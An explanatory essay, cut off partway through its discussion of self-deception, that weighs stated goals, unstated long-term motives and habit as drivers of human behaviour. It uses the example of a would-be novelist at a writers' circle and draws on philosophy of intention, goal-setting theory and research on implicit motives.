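# Do people's stated goals drive their behaviour, or do goals they never put into words?

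## What the dispute is about

People usually explain what they do by naming a goal. A student says she is studying to get a better job, and a man on a diet says he wants to lose weight. Psychologists, philosophers and economists disagree about how much these stated goals drive people's behaviour, partly because people often name a goal and then do little to reach it.

There are three main positions. The *stated-goal view* is that the aims people put into words steer their actions, if imperfectly. The *unstated-goal view* is that people's actions are steered by long-term goals they never put into words, such as winning respect. The *reactive view* is that most action serves no long-term goal, and that people respond to their immediate situation and to what has recently worked.

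For example, a woman says she wants to write a novel. She spends Tuesday, her free evening, at a writers' circle, but she writes very little. On the stated-goal view, she does want to write the novel, and this gets her to the circle, but the wish is too weak to get her through a chapter. On the unstated-goal view, she wants status among people who write, or simply company, and she might be offended to hear it. On the reactive view, she goes out of habit because it is Tuesday.

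In *The curse of identity*, Sotala (2011) illustrates unstated goals with the many people who intend to become published authors but never practise, because they want the identity of a writer. His main evidence is his own experience. After helping to found the Finnish Pirate Party, he became its spokesman, which meant giving reporters instant answers by phone, and by his own account he was terrible at it. He explains this by saying that his mind had, without his noticing, replaced the goal of helping the party with the goal of appearing to do prestigious work for it. One reader objected that damaging your own cause is a poor way to win prestige. Sotala replied that it depends on what the person considers prestigious. That is a fair reply, but it makes the explanation harder to refute, since almost any choice looks prestigious to somebody.

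Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, discusses a man much like the novelist, who wants to be the best comedian ever and prepares by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon explains this without a hidden motive. Most ways of spending an evening won't make someone a comedian, just as most possible answers to a calculus question are wrong, which is why an eight-year-old would fail the test. In Salamon's account, people mostly act from habit or impulse, or remember their goal and pick something that feels connected with it. The last explanation fits the writers' circle fairly well but fully supports neither position, because the stated goal determines what the evening is about without making it useful.

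*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) proposes that people too often attribute actions to planning rather than habit, because planning takes conscious attention and habit often does not. This hypothesis still needs testing.

Each of the three readings may be true of a different time in the woman's history. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), recall the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation about games. Someone joins a football match for the exercise or to see friends, then wants to win once it is under way. Similarly, the woman may have joined the circle for the novel, stayed for the company, and now go out of habit on Tuesdays. The dispute is about why she goes now.

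### The terms

A *goal* is an outcome that an agent represents and adjusts its actions to bring about. Holton and colleagues define the word in nearly the same way, and they distinguish a goal from the actions that lead to it and from how much the outcome is worth. The adjusting matters because people foresee many results that they are not aiming at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a man who is paid to pump water into a house and carries on after learning that the water is poisoned. He knows he is poisoning the people inside, but he neither intends nor desires it. Similarly, the woman may know that Tuesdays bring her company, but company is her goal only if she would change what she does to get it.

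A *stated goal* is a goal a person says they have, aloud, in writing or in inner speech. A person can state a goal without having it, as the woman does if she would adjust nothing for the sake of a novel. An *unverbalised goal* guides a person's actions even though the person does not state it and may be unable to. Such goals are likely to lie behind statements about what sort of person one is. Hazard (2019), in *The Actionable Version of "Keep Your Identity Small"*, treats an identity as someone's main strategy for meeting their needs. A passage that Sotala quotes in the discussion below that essay applies the idea to writers, who say "I am a writer" but don't mention the income, status and friends that being a writer is supposed to bring.

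An *intention* is a person's settled decision to do or achieve something, which is more than a strong wish, and a stated goal usually reports one. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of partial plans that feed into further reasoning. Once the woman has decided to write a novel, for example, she has to work out when she will write it and what she will give up. Holton and colleagues note that intentions are also stable, in that it takes more contrary evidence to reopen one than it took to form it. But a person can have an intention before acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. So the fact that the woman has written little does not show that she lacks the intention, although never having thought about when she would write would count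 against her having it. How often intentions lead to behaviour is a separate, empirical question.

Psychologists who study learning draw a different distinction, between *goal-directed action* and *habit*. A goal-directed action is chosen for its expected outcome, so it changes when the outcome loses its value or the action stops producing it. A habit is a learned response that a familiar context sets off. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* adopts a definition in which a habit runs regardless of how desirable its outcome currently is. Animal researchers developed the standard test for the difference, so calling an action goal-directed doesn't imply that the goal was put into words. Whether a goal still lies behind a habit is a major controversy, as *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* notes.

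A *reactive agent* responds to present cues and recent rewards without planning for distant outcomes. Much of its behaviour is habit, but some is not, such as taking a biscuit because the plate is close by.

### Accuracy, effect and time horizon

Arguments about people like the novelist tend to treat three questions as one. Is her description of herself accurate? Does it affect what she does? How far ahead are her actions aimed? Answering one does not settle the others.

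A person's stated goal can accurately describe their behaviour without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. Atmospheric pressure determines both the reading and whether a storm comes, so the reading is a good guide to the storm, but moving the dial by hand doesn't change the weather. Similarly, a man on a bus who thinks "I want to get off at the next stop" may be right about what he wants, but may have got off there even if he had been humming a tune instead.

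A stated goal can also change a person's behaviour a good deal even if they didn't have that goal when they stated it. Suppose a man tells his colleagues that he wants to run a marathon, when he only wants to seem like the kind of person who would. One colleague signs him up, another asks every Monday how the training is going, and by spring he is running thirty miles a week.

Whether a goal is stated is separate from how far off it is. OpenEvo's *Goals, Behaviors, and Outcomes*, a Max Planck teaching page, allows for goals that are more or less explicit and outcomes that arrive sooner or later. "I'm going to put the kettle on" states a goal that is about a minute away. A woman might go to a writers' circle to laugh with a particular friend that evening, or to become, over ten years, someone local writers look up to. She may leave both reasons unsaid, but only the ten-year reason supports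 the unstated-goal view. Evidence that people act for reasons they do not give is often taken as evidence for deep, lasting motives, but an unspoken reason may last only an evening.

### What it means for a goal to drive behaviour

X drives a person's behaviour if changing X, with the rest held fixed, changes the behaviour. Philosophers and statisticians call a suitably clean change of this kind an *intervention*. The size of the effect is a difference between two settings of X in the same circumstances:

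effect of X in circumstances B = (behaviour when X is set to x, in B) − (behaviour when X is set to x′, in B)

For the novelist, X might be whether she has the goal of writing a novel, and the behaviour might be how many Tuesdays a month she attends.

The effect of a goal depends on the circumstances, including the person's other motives. Suppose that either the novel or the circle's esteem is enough on its own to bring her out four Tuesdays a month. If she loses the goal but keeps the esteem, she still comes four times, so losing the goal has no effect. If the esteem is already gone, losing the goal takes her from four Tuesdays to none. A finding of no effect is therefore weak evidence that a goal doesn't drive behaviour.

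Holding the rest fixed is the hard part. The philosophers Woodward and Hitchcock set four conditions on an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, and each of them rules out a mistake that one could easily make about the novelist:

- The intervention alone must settle whether she has the goal, so that her earlier reasons for wanting a novel no longer bear on it.
- It must not affect her attendance by some other route. If the leader of the circle savages her chapters and she abandons the book, she may also stay away because she cannot face him.
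- It must not itself result from something that affects attendance separately. A new baby could put an end to both the novel and the Tuesdays.
- It must leave the other causes of her attendance, such as her friendships and her bus route, as they were.

The second condition also separates a statement from the intention behind it. Patients in a drug trial can recover because of a placebo effect even when the drug itself does nothing. Similarly, if people work harder after a researcher asks them to write down a goal, the cause may be the act of writing or a feeling that somebody will check, rather than a change in their intentions.

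The novelist's intention and what she says about it could change separately. She could privately give up the novel but go on telling everyone about it. If her behaviour then changed, the intention had been affecting it. Or she could keep the intention but stop mentioning it. Any change would then come from her silence, perhaps because people no longer ask how the novel is going. This second kind of effect would give only weak support to the view that stated goals drive behaviour. It would show that talking about a goal has consequences, which hardly anyone denies, but not whether people know their own aims and act on them.

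### Three changes to her Tuesdays

The three views lead to different expectations about what the woman will do if her situation changes. In the table, standing is assumed to be the unstated goal.

| Change | Stated-goal view | Unstated-goal view | Reactive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives up the novel | She stops going | She keeps going, perhaps with a new project to talk about | She keeps going |
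| The circle stops conferring esteem | She keeps going as long as it helps the novel | She stops, and looks for esteem elsewhere | She keeps going from habit, or drifts away as the evenings disappoint her |
| The circle moves to another day and place | She follows it | She follows it | She tends to stop going |

The first comparison works only if she gives up the novel privately. A writers' circle may admire only people with a book on the way, so if she announced her decision, she would lose the circle's esteem along with the goal. If she then stopped attending, the unstated-goal view would explain it just as well. Her writing provides a second measure. She should stop writing her few pages when she gives up the novel if she writes them for its sake, but continue if she writes them to have something to read aloud.

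Anyone predicting how she will respond to a loss of esteem has to name her goal in advance. If her real goal is company, the members would have to become cold, not just unimpressed by her, to frustrate it. Someone who names the goal only afterwards can switch from esteem to company to something else each time a prediction fails. Hazard proposes that people cling to a behaviour to the degree that it is their only means of meeting an important need, which makes the prediction more precise. A woman whose colleagues already admire her should therefore mind the circle's indifference less than a woman who gets admiration nowhere else.

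If she keeps coming after the esteem has gone, her behaviour looks like habit but may not be. *Stimulus control of habits* warns against defining habits as behaviour that doesn't respond to such changes, because this treats a failure to detect a difference as proof that there is none. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that researchers wrongly class goal-directed actions as habits when the outcome has not properly lost its value. The woman may not have noticed that the circle no longer admires her, or the one member whose opinion she cares about may still think she is brilliant.

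A woman who pursues standing and a reactive agent who follows recent rewards also overlap, since both eventually stop coming, but the timing helps tell them apart. Suppose the circle announces that from next month manuscripts will circulate without names, so the criticism will be as useful as ever but nobody will get credit. The woman who pursues standing can skip the first anonymous meeting because she can foresee what it will be like. The reactive agent has to sit through a few disappointing evenings first, and she does not then look for admiration elsewhere.

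When the group moves, its members should stay the same and the new room should be no harder to reach, or the journey alone could explain her absence. The move then removes the cues of Tuesday, the usual walk and the familiar door. Even so, a few missed Thursdays would not settle much, since a weak commitment to the novel could also cause them. Her behaviour after missing them is better evidence. A woman with a goal, stated or not, will put the new evening in her diary or ask a friend for a lift, while a reactive agent will find something else to do on Thursdays.

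## The case that stated goals steer behaviour

When a woman announces in January that she is going to write a novel, the stated-goal view implies that her decision should still affect what she does in March. By then she rarely thinks about the decision, and on most evenings she could do something more pleasant than write. Defenders of the view therefore need to explain how a goal continues to influence behaviour. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, most of which are compatible with one another.

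### Intentions as plans

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons why people decide things in advance instead of waiting to see what they feel like doing. They may have little time to think when they have to act, so it helps to have done the thinking earlier. They also need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, which is hard if nobody knows what they are going to do.

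His example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Having decided to go, he can stop comparing going with staying, and his wife can plan to meet him. But he now has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He rules out the afternoon limousine, whatever its merits, because he is meeting an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only when choosing between those two. If he settles on a cab at six, he will normally try to take one when he sees that it is six.

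An intention to be in San Francisco limits what else someone can consistently plan, while a desire to be there does not. He can reasonably want to take a limousine and also want to see a friend, even if he can't do both. But if he intends to do both, he has made a mistake and needs to change his plans.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this theory into a design for an agent, human or artificial, with limited time to think. The agent quickly checks each new option against her existing plans and deliberates only about those that fit, unless an override flags a conflicting option as important enough to consider. If the override is too sensitive, she reconsiders after every surprise and her plans save her no thought, but if it is not sensitive enough, she carries on when she ought to stop.

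Suppose a friend of the novelist suggests a Spanish class on Tuesdays. She says she is busy and thinks no more about it. Her goal has affected what she does, although she has not thought about the novel's merits or compared it with learning Spanish. If Bratman is right, much of a goal's influence comes from keeping people from seriously considering other options, and an observer who sees only what they do will tend to miss it.

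Plans would save little thought if people kept reopening them. Bratman imagines going to the theatre instead of a piano concert, then finding that the tickets cost more than he expected. He might choose the concert if he thought it over again. But thinking it over also has a cost, especially if he has arranged other things around the play. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if

benefit of switching > cost of reconsidering

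so it can be reasonable to stick to a plan that one would have dropped on reflection. People seldom make this calculation. Bratman thinks that habit usually determines whether they reconsider, which gives habit a place inside the stated-goal view. The novelist's decision may last until March partly because she is in the habit of leaving her decisions alone.

The theory partly describes how a rational planner ought to think, which limits what it can predict. Bratman holds that it is irrational to intend an end, believe a step is necessary for it, and not intend the step. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can avoid this irrationality either by intending the step or by giving up the end. A woman who realises that writing a novel would take up her weekends can therefore stay coherent by dropping the novel.

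### Why goals are stable

Psychologists have found that people hold on to goals, often so firmly that it lowers their scores in experiments. This may be partly because people hate to waste what they have already invested, but an experiment that Holton and colleagues describe suggests there is also another reason. Adults and children chose between two goals, and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who learned this after choosing tended to stay with their choice, although they had not yet invested anything in it.

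Attention seems to be part of the reason. In another study that Holton and colleagues report, the people who stuck most firmly to a goal when a better one was available were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. This resembles the filter in Bratman's theory, except that it affects what people notice as well as what they consider. People in the study still responded when their own goal became less valuable, but they responded less to an equal improvement in an alternative.

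Ignoring alternatives can be useful because preferences change as a reward gets close. Holton and colleagues use the example of someone who plans in the morning to cook lasagne, then passes a takeaway on the way home. Psychologists often describe the effect of delay with a hyperbolic formula:

present value = size of reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1 per hour, the takeaway is worth 6 and available at seven, and the lasagne is worth 10 and ready at eight. At noon the takeaway has a present value of 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 and the lasagne 10 ÷ 9, or about 1.11, so the person prefers the lasagne. At seven the takeaway has a present value of 6 and the lasagne 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so the person prefers the takeaway. The preference reverses at half past six, although neither meal has changed. A person who decides at noon and does not reconsider gets the lasagne.

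The evidence that goals protect people in this way is less direct. Holton and colleagues cite a study in which reminding people of a personal goal, such as studying, made them slower to recognise the word for a relevant temptation, such as "basketball". This does not show that they would turn down a game of basketball.

Holton and colleagues also propose that a goal can produce rewards of its own. A child may spend half an hour building a tower of blocks, then happily knock it over as soon as it is finished. Adults may need such rewards when what they value is remote or abstract. For a novelist, publication is years away and may never happen, but once she sets a goal of finishing chapter three by Easter, she can enjoy her progress towards that goal.

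These findings are stronger evidence that goals steer behaviour than that *stated* goals do. Someone who wanted other writers' respect but never said so could pursue it just as stubbornly and be just as likely to overlook alternatives. People may also put less thought into choosing goals than into pursuing them. In one study that Holton and colleagues describe, participants tended to pick whichever goal had been rewarding before, but then planned flexibly how to reach it.

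### How goals improve performance

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed goal-setting theory, which deals more directly with goals that people put into words. Their main claim is that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when someone tells them to do their best. They propose that such a goal works in four ways: it directs attention towards what is relevant to it, increases effort, makes people persist for longer, and leads them to look for better strategies.

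In an early experiment by Locke, people received feedback on several aspects of their driving but improved only on those for which they had goals. Goals can also lead people to search for strategies. In a field study, researchers asked logging-truck drivers to load their trucks closer to the legal weight limit, and some drivers modified their trucks so that they could judge the weight before they reached the weighing station.

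The fourth mechanism matters most for people like Salamon's would-be comedian, who prepares by watching cartoons. He could watch them attentively, with great effort, and for ten years, without getting any funnier. He needs to notice that his method isn't working. A specific goal such as "perform five new minutes on Friday and get three laughs" would help, because he would know by Saturday if he had failed. If his goal were to "become the best comedian ever", he might not find out for decades.

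In many of these experiments somebody else set the goal, often an employer or a researcher who would see the result. Participants may have worked harder to please that person, in which case the goal they stated was not quite the one they were pursuing. But the drivers who modified their trucks were at least trying to carry heavier loads, whatever their motive.

### Reasons as causes

A stated goal could produce an action through planning or goal-setting. Donald Davidson's work on reasons bears on the separate question of whether it did so on a particular occasion.

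When Davidson published his argument in 1963, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On that view, the sentence explained the kneeling by showing what Gilbert was trying to do, much as you might explain a chess move by pointing out the threat. It did not cite his decision as a cause of the kneeling.

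Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, takes a reason to consist of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, and a belief that the action will serve it. He accepts that giving a reason describes the action in a new way, but argues that someone can have a reason for an action and do it for a different reason. For example, a driver approaching a turn who knows he ought to signal might raise his arm to wave to a friend on the pavement instead. The need to signal explains why he raised his arm only if he raised it because of that need, and Davidson could see no good account of this "because" except that the reason caused the action.

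Some philosophers disagree and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat acting in order to achieve something as a basic idea that does not involve causation by a mental state. Being caused by an intention is also not enough to make an action intentional. Suppose a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he starts shaking. He did not shake intentionally. Davidson's argument is still strong as a claim about what an explanation needs, since without something like a cause it is hard to say what separates the reason a person acted on from the other reasons they had.

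The novelist's book, her friends and the circle's admiration would each make sense of her going. Davidson's argument doesn't establish which of them makes her go, so it provides no evidence that the stated one does. It does provide a standard of proof, which unstated motives also have to meet. People who explain the novelist by her wish for admiration often show only that it would make sense of her going, which establishes that she had the motive but not that it made her go.

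Davidson also helps answer the common objection that people who act against their stated goals cannot really have them. In his account of weakness of will, the reason that most strongly moves a person to act need not be the one they consider best. A man on a diet can eat a slice of cake while sincerely thinking it better not to. His goal may still have given him some motivation to refuse, and on another day that motivation may be strong enough to stop him. But if the goal never stops him or even leads him to eat less, there is little reason to count it among the causes of what he eats.

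### Making a description come true

This section has so far covered goals that people already had when they stated them. Some philosophers think people can also describe themselves in a certain way first and then act to fit the description.

The way people talk about the future gives this idea some support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people usually express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which sounds like a prediction. "I intend to do it, but I might not" also sounds odd. One explanation is that an intention is, or at least involves, a belief about what one will do. But for that belief to guide action, something has to move the person to make it true.

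In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) proposes that people have a motive to act in line with how they see themselves, because they want to make sense to themselves. Most people have walked into a kitchen, forgotten why they came, and stood there until they remembered. Not knowing what they were doing stopped them, even though they could have done many other things there. Similarly, a woman who thinks of herself as writing a novel can make sense of an evening at her desk more easily than an idle evening, and on Velleman's account this gives her an extra reason to sit down and write.

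Velleman (2009), in *The Self as Narrator*, compares the idea that people create themselves by describing themselves to a rabbit that pulls itself out of a hat. The idea is less paradoxical if a description only influences which of the things they were already able and somewhat inclined to do they choose. For example, a woman who calls herself a novelist may spend a free Sunday writing as a result, even though the description won't give her talent.

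Velleman's motive is private, whereas McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, emphasises other people. She argues against the common view that people know their own minds by a kind of inner perception, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Moran. In it, a woman perceives everything in her own mind without error but cannot affect any of it. Her reports would be accurate, but she would relate to her own mind as a telepath relates to a stranger's, and something would be badly wrong with her. McGeer concludes that the authority people have when they speak about themselves must come from more than accuracy.

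In McGeer's account, a person who is asked what she wants considers what it would be appropriate for her to want, given her situation, rather than finding the answer by introspection. She then commits herself to behaving accordingly. Others rely on what she says to know what to expect of her, and they hold her to it. In time she learns to hold herself to it. The man in the marathon example kept running because of his colleagues, but on McGeer's account he might eventually train on a day when nobody would ask, because he had said that he would.

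A person's statement of their motives can steer their behaviour even if it was inaccurate when they made it, so evidence that people describe their motives badly would not by itself show that their descriptions have no effect.

McGeer's own account includes one limit on this mechanism. When people's words and actions don't match, they can change what they do, but they can also retract, apologise or make excuses, and excuses are often easier. A specific, recent and public statement should be harder to retract, so "I'll send you the first chapter on Friday" should affect the novelist more than "I'm working on something".

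A statement may also take the place of the action. Salamon writes that putting "thank-you notes for wedding gifts" on a to-do list made her feel she had dealt with the matter. She also imagines a woman who lives on money borrowed from friends and insists she wants a job, but is not trying very hard to find one. The woman has an obvious motive for saying she wants one. On McGeer's account, her friends should hold her to what she says, but they can do so only if they can see how hard she is looking.

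*Elusive reasons* (2003) argues from psychological research that people can shape their own attitudes and still lack authority when they describe them. If so, someone who sets their own goal may still describe it wrongly.

The wish to make sense also doesn't explain why a person adopts one description over another. The woman could have called herself a potter, bought some clay, and made that true instead. Something other than that wish made her say "novelist", perhaps an unstated desire to impress people. The stated-goal view can accept this, because announcing a novel may still lead her to write one, even if she announced it out of vanity.

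### Acts that nobody has an urge to do

Salamon thinks that goals, together with some planning, move people to do useful things they have no urge to do. By goals she means the things people tell themselves they are aiming at. An urge is a pull towards an action that depends on the present situation and fades when the situation changes, such as the pull of a hot drink on the table. Urges can get a person to the fridge or make them sprint in a ball game. When Salamon gets into her car, she has an urge for it to work, but an oil change is never what she would most like to be doing. If she relied on urges, she would never have the car serviced. Since people do get their cars serviced, something other than urges must be moving them.

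In a later discussion of the same argument, Salamon pointed out that other people's approval often supplies the missing urge. People wear seat belts partly because their parents or friends would otherwise think them reckless. They wash so that nobody will smell them, and tidy the house because visitors are coming. She thinks approval also helps people keep up exercise, study and saving for retirement. By contrast, nobody disapproves of dark cars, and many people buy them, even though she roughly estimates that driving a light-coloured car reduces a person's risk of dying on the road by about 20%. Most drivers have probably never heard that figure, though, which weakens the comparison.

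This reply removes much of the original argument. Much behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a distant goal may be a series of responses to what other people will think this week. Salamon thinks people are as bad at planning for status as they are at planning for health, so she does not conclude that they secretly care only about status. She notes that most people who are unhappily single do not systematically practise their social skills. One reader objected that people spend years at law school or medical school for status, but those courses come with deadlines, grades and classmates, the kind of immediate incentives Salamon had in mind.

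Approval does not explain the oil change very well, since hardly anyone knows or cares when a neighbour last had one. But the driver might be responding to a cue, such as a dashboard warning light, so even Salamon's best example does not prove that a goal drives the behaviour each time.

A narrower claim survives. Approval and other prompts can get people through the steps of a long project, but somebody has to arrange the prompts, and people sometimes do this for themselves with a distant outcome in mind. For example, a woman who wants to get fit might ring a friend and arrange to run together every Saturday, because she knows she would be ashamed to leave him waiting in the park. On Saturday morning, the thought of her friend gets her out of bed, which a reactive account can easily explain. The phone call is harder to explain this way, because she made it on a Wednesday evening when nobody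 was expecting her to do anything.

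## The case that unstated long-term goals steer behaviour

A woman who runs with a friend every Saturday may tell herself that she wants to get fit. She may also want his company, or want him to think well of her, and never put either wish into words. Two theories hold that lasting aims of this kind steer much of what people do. The psychologist David McClelland thought that people struggle to name their deepest motives because they acquired them before they could talk. The biologist Robert Trivers, and several writers who followed him, think that people overlook some of their motives because this makes those motives easier to hide from others.

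### McClelland's two systems

As a young man, McClelland noticed that the values people professed in church on Sundays had little to do with how they behaved on other days. He later wrote that he had little faith in what people claimed to value when they filled in questionnaires (quoted in Schultheiss and Brunstein's *Introduction*, 2010). In the late 1940s he and John Atkinson looked for a way to measure motives without asking people about them. They began with hunger, and had people write stories about pictures that suggested food. Those who had fasted for 16 hours wrote about getting food and going without it, while those who had just had breakfast did not. They soon moved on to motives they thought mattered more for success in life, starting with achievement.

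Most later research deals with three *implicit motives*, which are lasting tendencies to find certain kinds of experience rewarding. According to *Implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Köllner, 2021), people with a strong achievement motive enjoy mastering difficult tasks on their own, and people with a strong affiliation motive enjoy close and friendly relationships. People with a strong power motive enjoy having an impact on others, which need not involve bullying. A teacher who loves the moment when a noisy class falls silent to listen to her may have a strong power motive.

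McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger set out the full theory in a 1989 paper, reprinted as *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (1992). They contrast implicit motives with *explicit motives*, which people ascribe to themselves. Thrash and Elliot summarise the differences in *Implicit and Self-Attributed Achievement Motives* (2002). Children form implicit motives through experiences of pleasure and distress, before they can say much about them. Explicit motives come later, from what other people tell them, and reflect their values. An activity enjoyable in itself arouses an implicit motive, while a demand or expectation arouses an explicit one. In McClelland's theory, implicit motives sustain what people do spontaneously over the years, and explicit motives govern their immediate answers and deliberate choices.

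Suppose a man says on a questionnaire that he values achievement, and volunteers for a hard project when his manager asks. If his implicit achievement motive is weak, he will get little pleasure from the work and may drift away from it over the following months. A colleague whose implicit motive is strong may spend his evenings restoring increasingly difficult clocks for twenty years, even though he would never call himself ambitious.

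Stated goals still matter in this theory. According to a set of lecture notes, Illinois State University's *Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives*, McClelland and his colleagues thought that the achievement motive supplies a general push to do something well, while conscious goals determine what a person tries to do well. Words can also arouse an implicit motive if people turn them into images. In experiments that Schultheiss and Köllner describe, researchers gave participants a goal that involved influencing or befriending someone, and guided some of them through imagining how they would pursue it. Implicit motives predicted commitment and performance only among those who had done this exercise. The novelist might find that "I'm going to finish the book" doesn't motivate her until she pictures herself reading from it to a full room.

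The evidence that these motives form early is fairly thin. Schultheiss's earlier *Implicit motives* (2008) reports that parents of children with a strong achievement motive tend to set demands slightly above what the child can already do, and to reward them warmly for managing alone. In one long-term study, adults whose parents had been permissive about sex and aggression during the child's early years had stronger power motives. But parents also pass on their genes, so these associations may not reflect upbringing. Schultheiss and Köllner also warn that early influences don't mean motives stop developing in childhood.

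### From a picture to a score

Researchers usually measure implicit motives with the *Picture Story Exercise*. *Measuring implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Pang, 2007) explains how to run it. The participant spends ten to fifteen seconds looking at a picture, such as one of a ship's captain talking to a passenger or two women in a laboratory. The picture then disappears, and the participant has about five minutes to write a story about who the people are, what they want, and how everything will turn out. The participant usually does this for four to eight pictures. The researcher avoids calling the exercise a test or hurrying the participant, because social pressure can itself arouse a motive.

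A good picture leaves room for interpretation. If a picture showed one boxer punching another, nearly everyone would write about a fight. A boxer staring into space could be imagining a knockout, resting between rounds of practice, or looking forward to an evening with his girlfriend, so the story depends more on who writes it.

Trained coders then search the stories for particular themes. In the system that McClelland and his colleagues published for achievement in 1953, the coder first decides whether anyone in the story is trying to meet a standard of excellence. If nobody is, the story scores zero. Otherwise it gets one point, plus one for each of seven further themes that it contains. Here is an invented story about the two women in the laboratory:

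> Anna is building a blood test more accurate than any before it. Dirty samples ruined her last three attempts. Tonight she has cleaned everything twice and is running the test again while Ruth watches. She pictures the right numbers coming up on the screen. At midnight they do, and she is too happy to go to bed.

| Theme | Evidence in the story | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of excellence | A test more accurate than any before it | 1 |
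| Stated wish to achieve | None, since Anna never says what she wants | 0 |
| Action towards the goal | She cleans everything and runs the test again | 1 |
| Anticipation of the result | She pictures the right numbers | 1 |
| Obstacle | Dirty samples | 1 |
| Help from someone else | None, since Ruth only watches | 0 |
| Feelings about the result | She is too happy to go to bed | 1 |
| Achievement as the main plot | The whole story is about the test | 1 |
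| **Total** | | **6** |

Another participant might write that Anna and Ruth have quarrelled and are making up over the microscope. That story would score for affiliation but not for achievement. A participant's result is the total across all their stories, because with only one picture the chance of finding any motive theme is below 40%.

As in the hunger experiment, researchers link these themes to motives by arousing a motive and seeing how people's stories change. To develop a measure of the power motive, for example, David Winter compared people exposed to charismatic speeches with people exposed to travel reports. Researchers then assume that someone who tells stories like those of the aroused group under neutral conditions has a strong motive all the time. This is the weakest step, because a temporary concern can produce the same themes. A person can write about food because they missed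 lunch, or about achievement because they have an exam on Friday.

If the scores reflect lasting motives, people should get similar scores when they take the test again. Schultheiss and Pang combined the available studies and found that the correlation between two sittings falls with time roughly as follows:

correlation = 0.71 − 0.13 × log₁₀(days between sittings)

This gives a correlation of 0.60 after a week, 0.37 after a year and 0.25 after ten years. Schultheiss and Pang consider this satisfactory, and note that scores on personality questionnaires decline at a similar rate. But a correlation of 0.37 allows people's rankings to change a great deal within a year, which fits poorly with a theory about motives that last for decades. Some of the change probably comes from imprecise measurement.

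A person's scores on different pictures in the same sitting also agree poorly. Atkinson argued that this is because expressing a motive in one story partly satisfies it, so it shows up less in the next. Schultheiss and Köllner report that tests of this idea have had mixed results. They give more support to another explanation, that each person's motives respond to particular situations. One man may write about power whenever he sees a couple but never when he sees a contest. Consistent with this, people's patterns of response to individual pictures were moderately stable over two weeks, and another team found the same over 18 months.

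Coding the stories used to be slow, but language models can now do it about as well as people. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) describes models trained on 85,028 sentences. When the models and the original coders strongly disagreed, new coders sided with the models 85% of the time. The models also reproduced the results of two classic experiments in which researchers had aroused a motive. *Motivational Computing* (2026) reports that a newer model does as well or better. Automatic coding makes much larger studies practical, but it doesn't make a participant's stories more consistent from year to year.

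### What the scores say about self-knowledge

The motives scored from stories people write about pictures are almost unrelated to the motives people say they have. Schultheiss and Köllner cite a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between these implicit and explicit motives was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power. To check whether the correlations were low because the two tests are so different, researchers wrote a questionnaire about the same pictures, with items that matched the themes coded in the stories. Its results didn't reliably match the story scores either. Schultheiss and Köllner conclude that people generally have no conscious access to the strength of their implicit motives.

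However, a low correlation can't show which measure is at fault, and the stories might be a poor measure of motivation. As Schultheiss and Brunstein acknowledge, the theory also has to specify what each kind of motive affects. Schultheiss describes an experiment with the sort of result the theory needs. Participants played a computer game in which a good score let them enter a high-score list and wipe out earlier players' entries. Those with a strong implicit power motive played better. Those who described themselves as dominant said they were more committed to reaching the top of the list, but did not play better. This was a single game, so it doesn't show whether story scores predict what people do over years.

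People's ignorance of their motives also has limits. Among 167 students, Thrash and Elliot found a correlation of 0.22 between implicit and explicit achievement motives. The two matched more closely in students who felt that they, rather than outside pressures, determined what they did. Thrash and Elliot also point out that McClelland did not define implicit motives as strictly unconscious. He and his colleagues thought people could discover them through rigorous self-examination.

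An implicit motive is less clearly a long-term *goal*, because it is closer to a lasting taste than to an outcome someone is trying to bring about. Thrash and Elliot argue that a motive is too general to guide behaviour precisely without more specific goals. *Realization of affiliation goals, interpersonal identity development, and well-being* attributes implicit motives mainly to conditioning in early childhood, the kind of learning the reactive view relies on. The teacher who loves a silent class may have looked forward to each lesson because the last one went well, without ever aiming at thirty years of influence over the young. McClelland's theory therefore gives more support to the claim that people's motives are lasting and unstated than to the claim that those motives are aimed at distant outcomes.

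### Motives that people hide from themselves

Accurate beliefs are useful, so it is puzzling that natural selection would produce people who deceive themselves. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that self-deception helps people deceive others. Someone who knows he is lying may give himself away and has to spend mental effort keeping track of the lie, while someone who believes what he is saying has neither problem.

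The psychologist Robert Kurzban developed a similar idea in his 2010 book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*. He argues that the mind consists of many specialised parts that don't share all their information, and compares the part that talks to other people to a government's press secretary. A press secretary who has never heard about an embarrassing decision can honestly deny it. On this view, the novelist would be sincere if she denied that she goes to the writers' circle to be admired.

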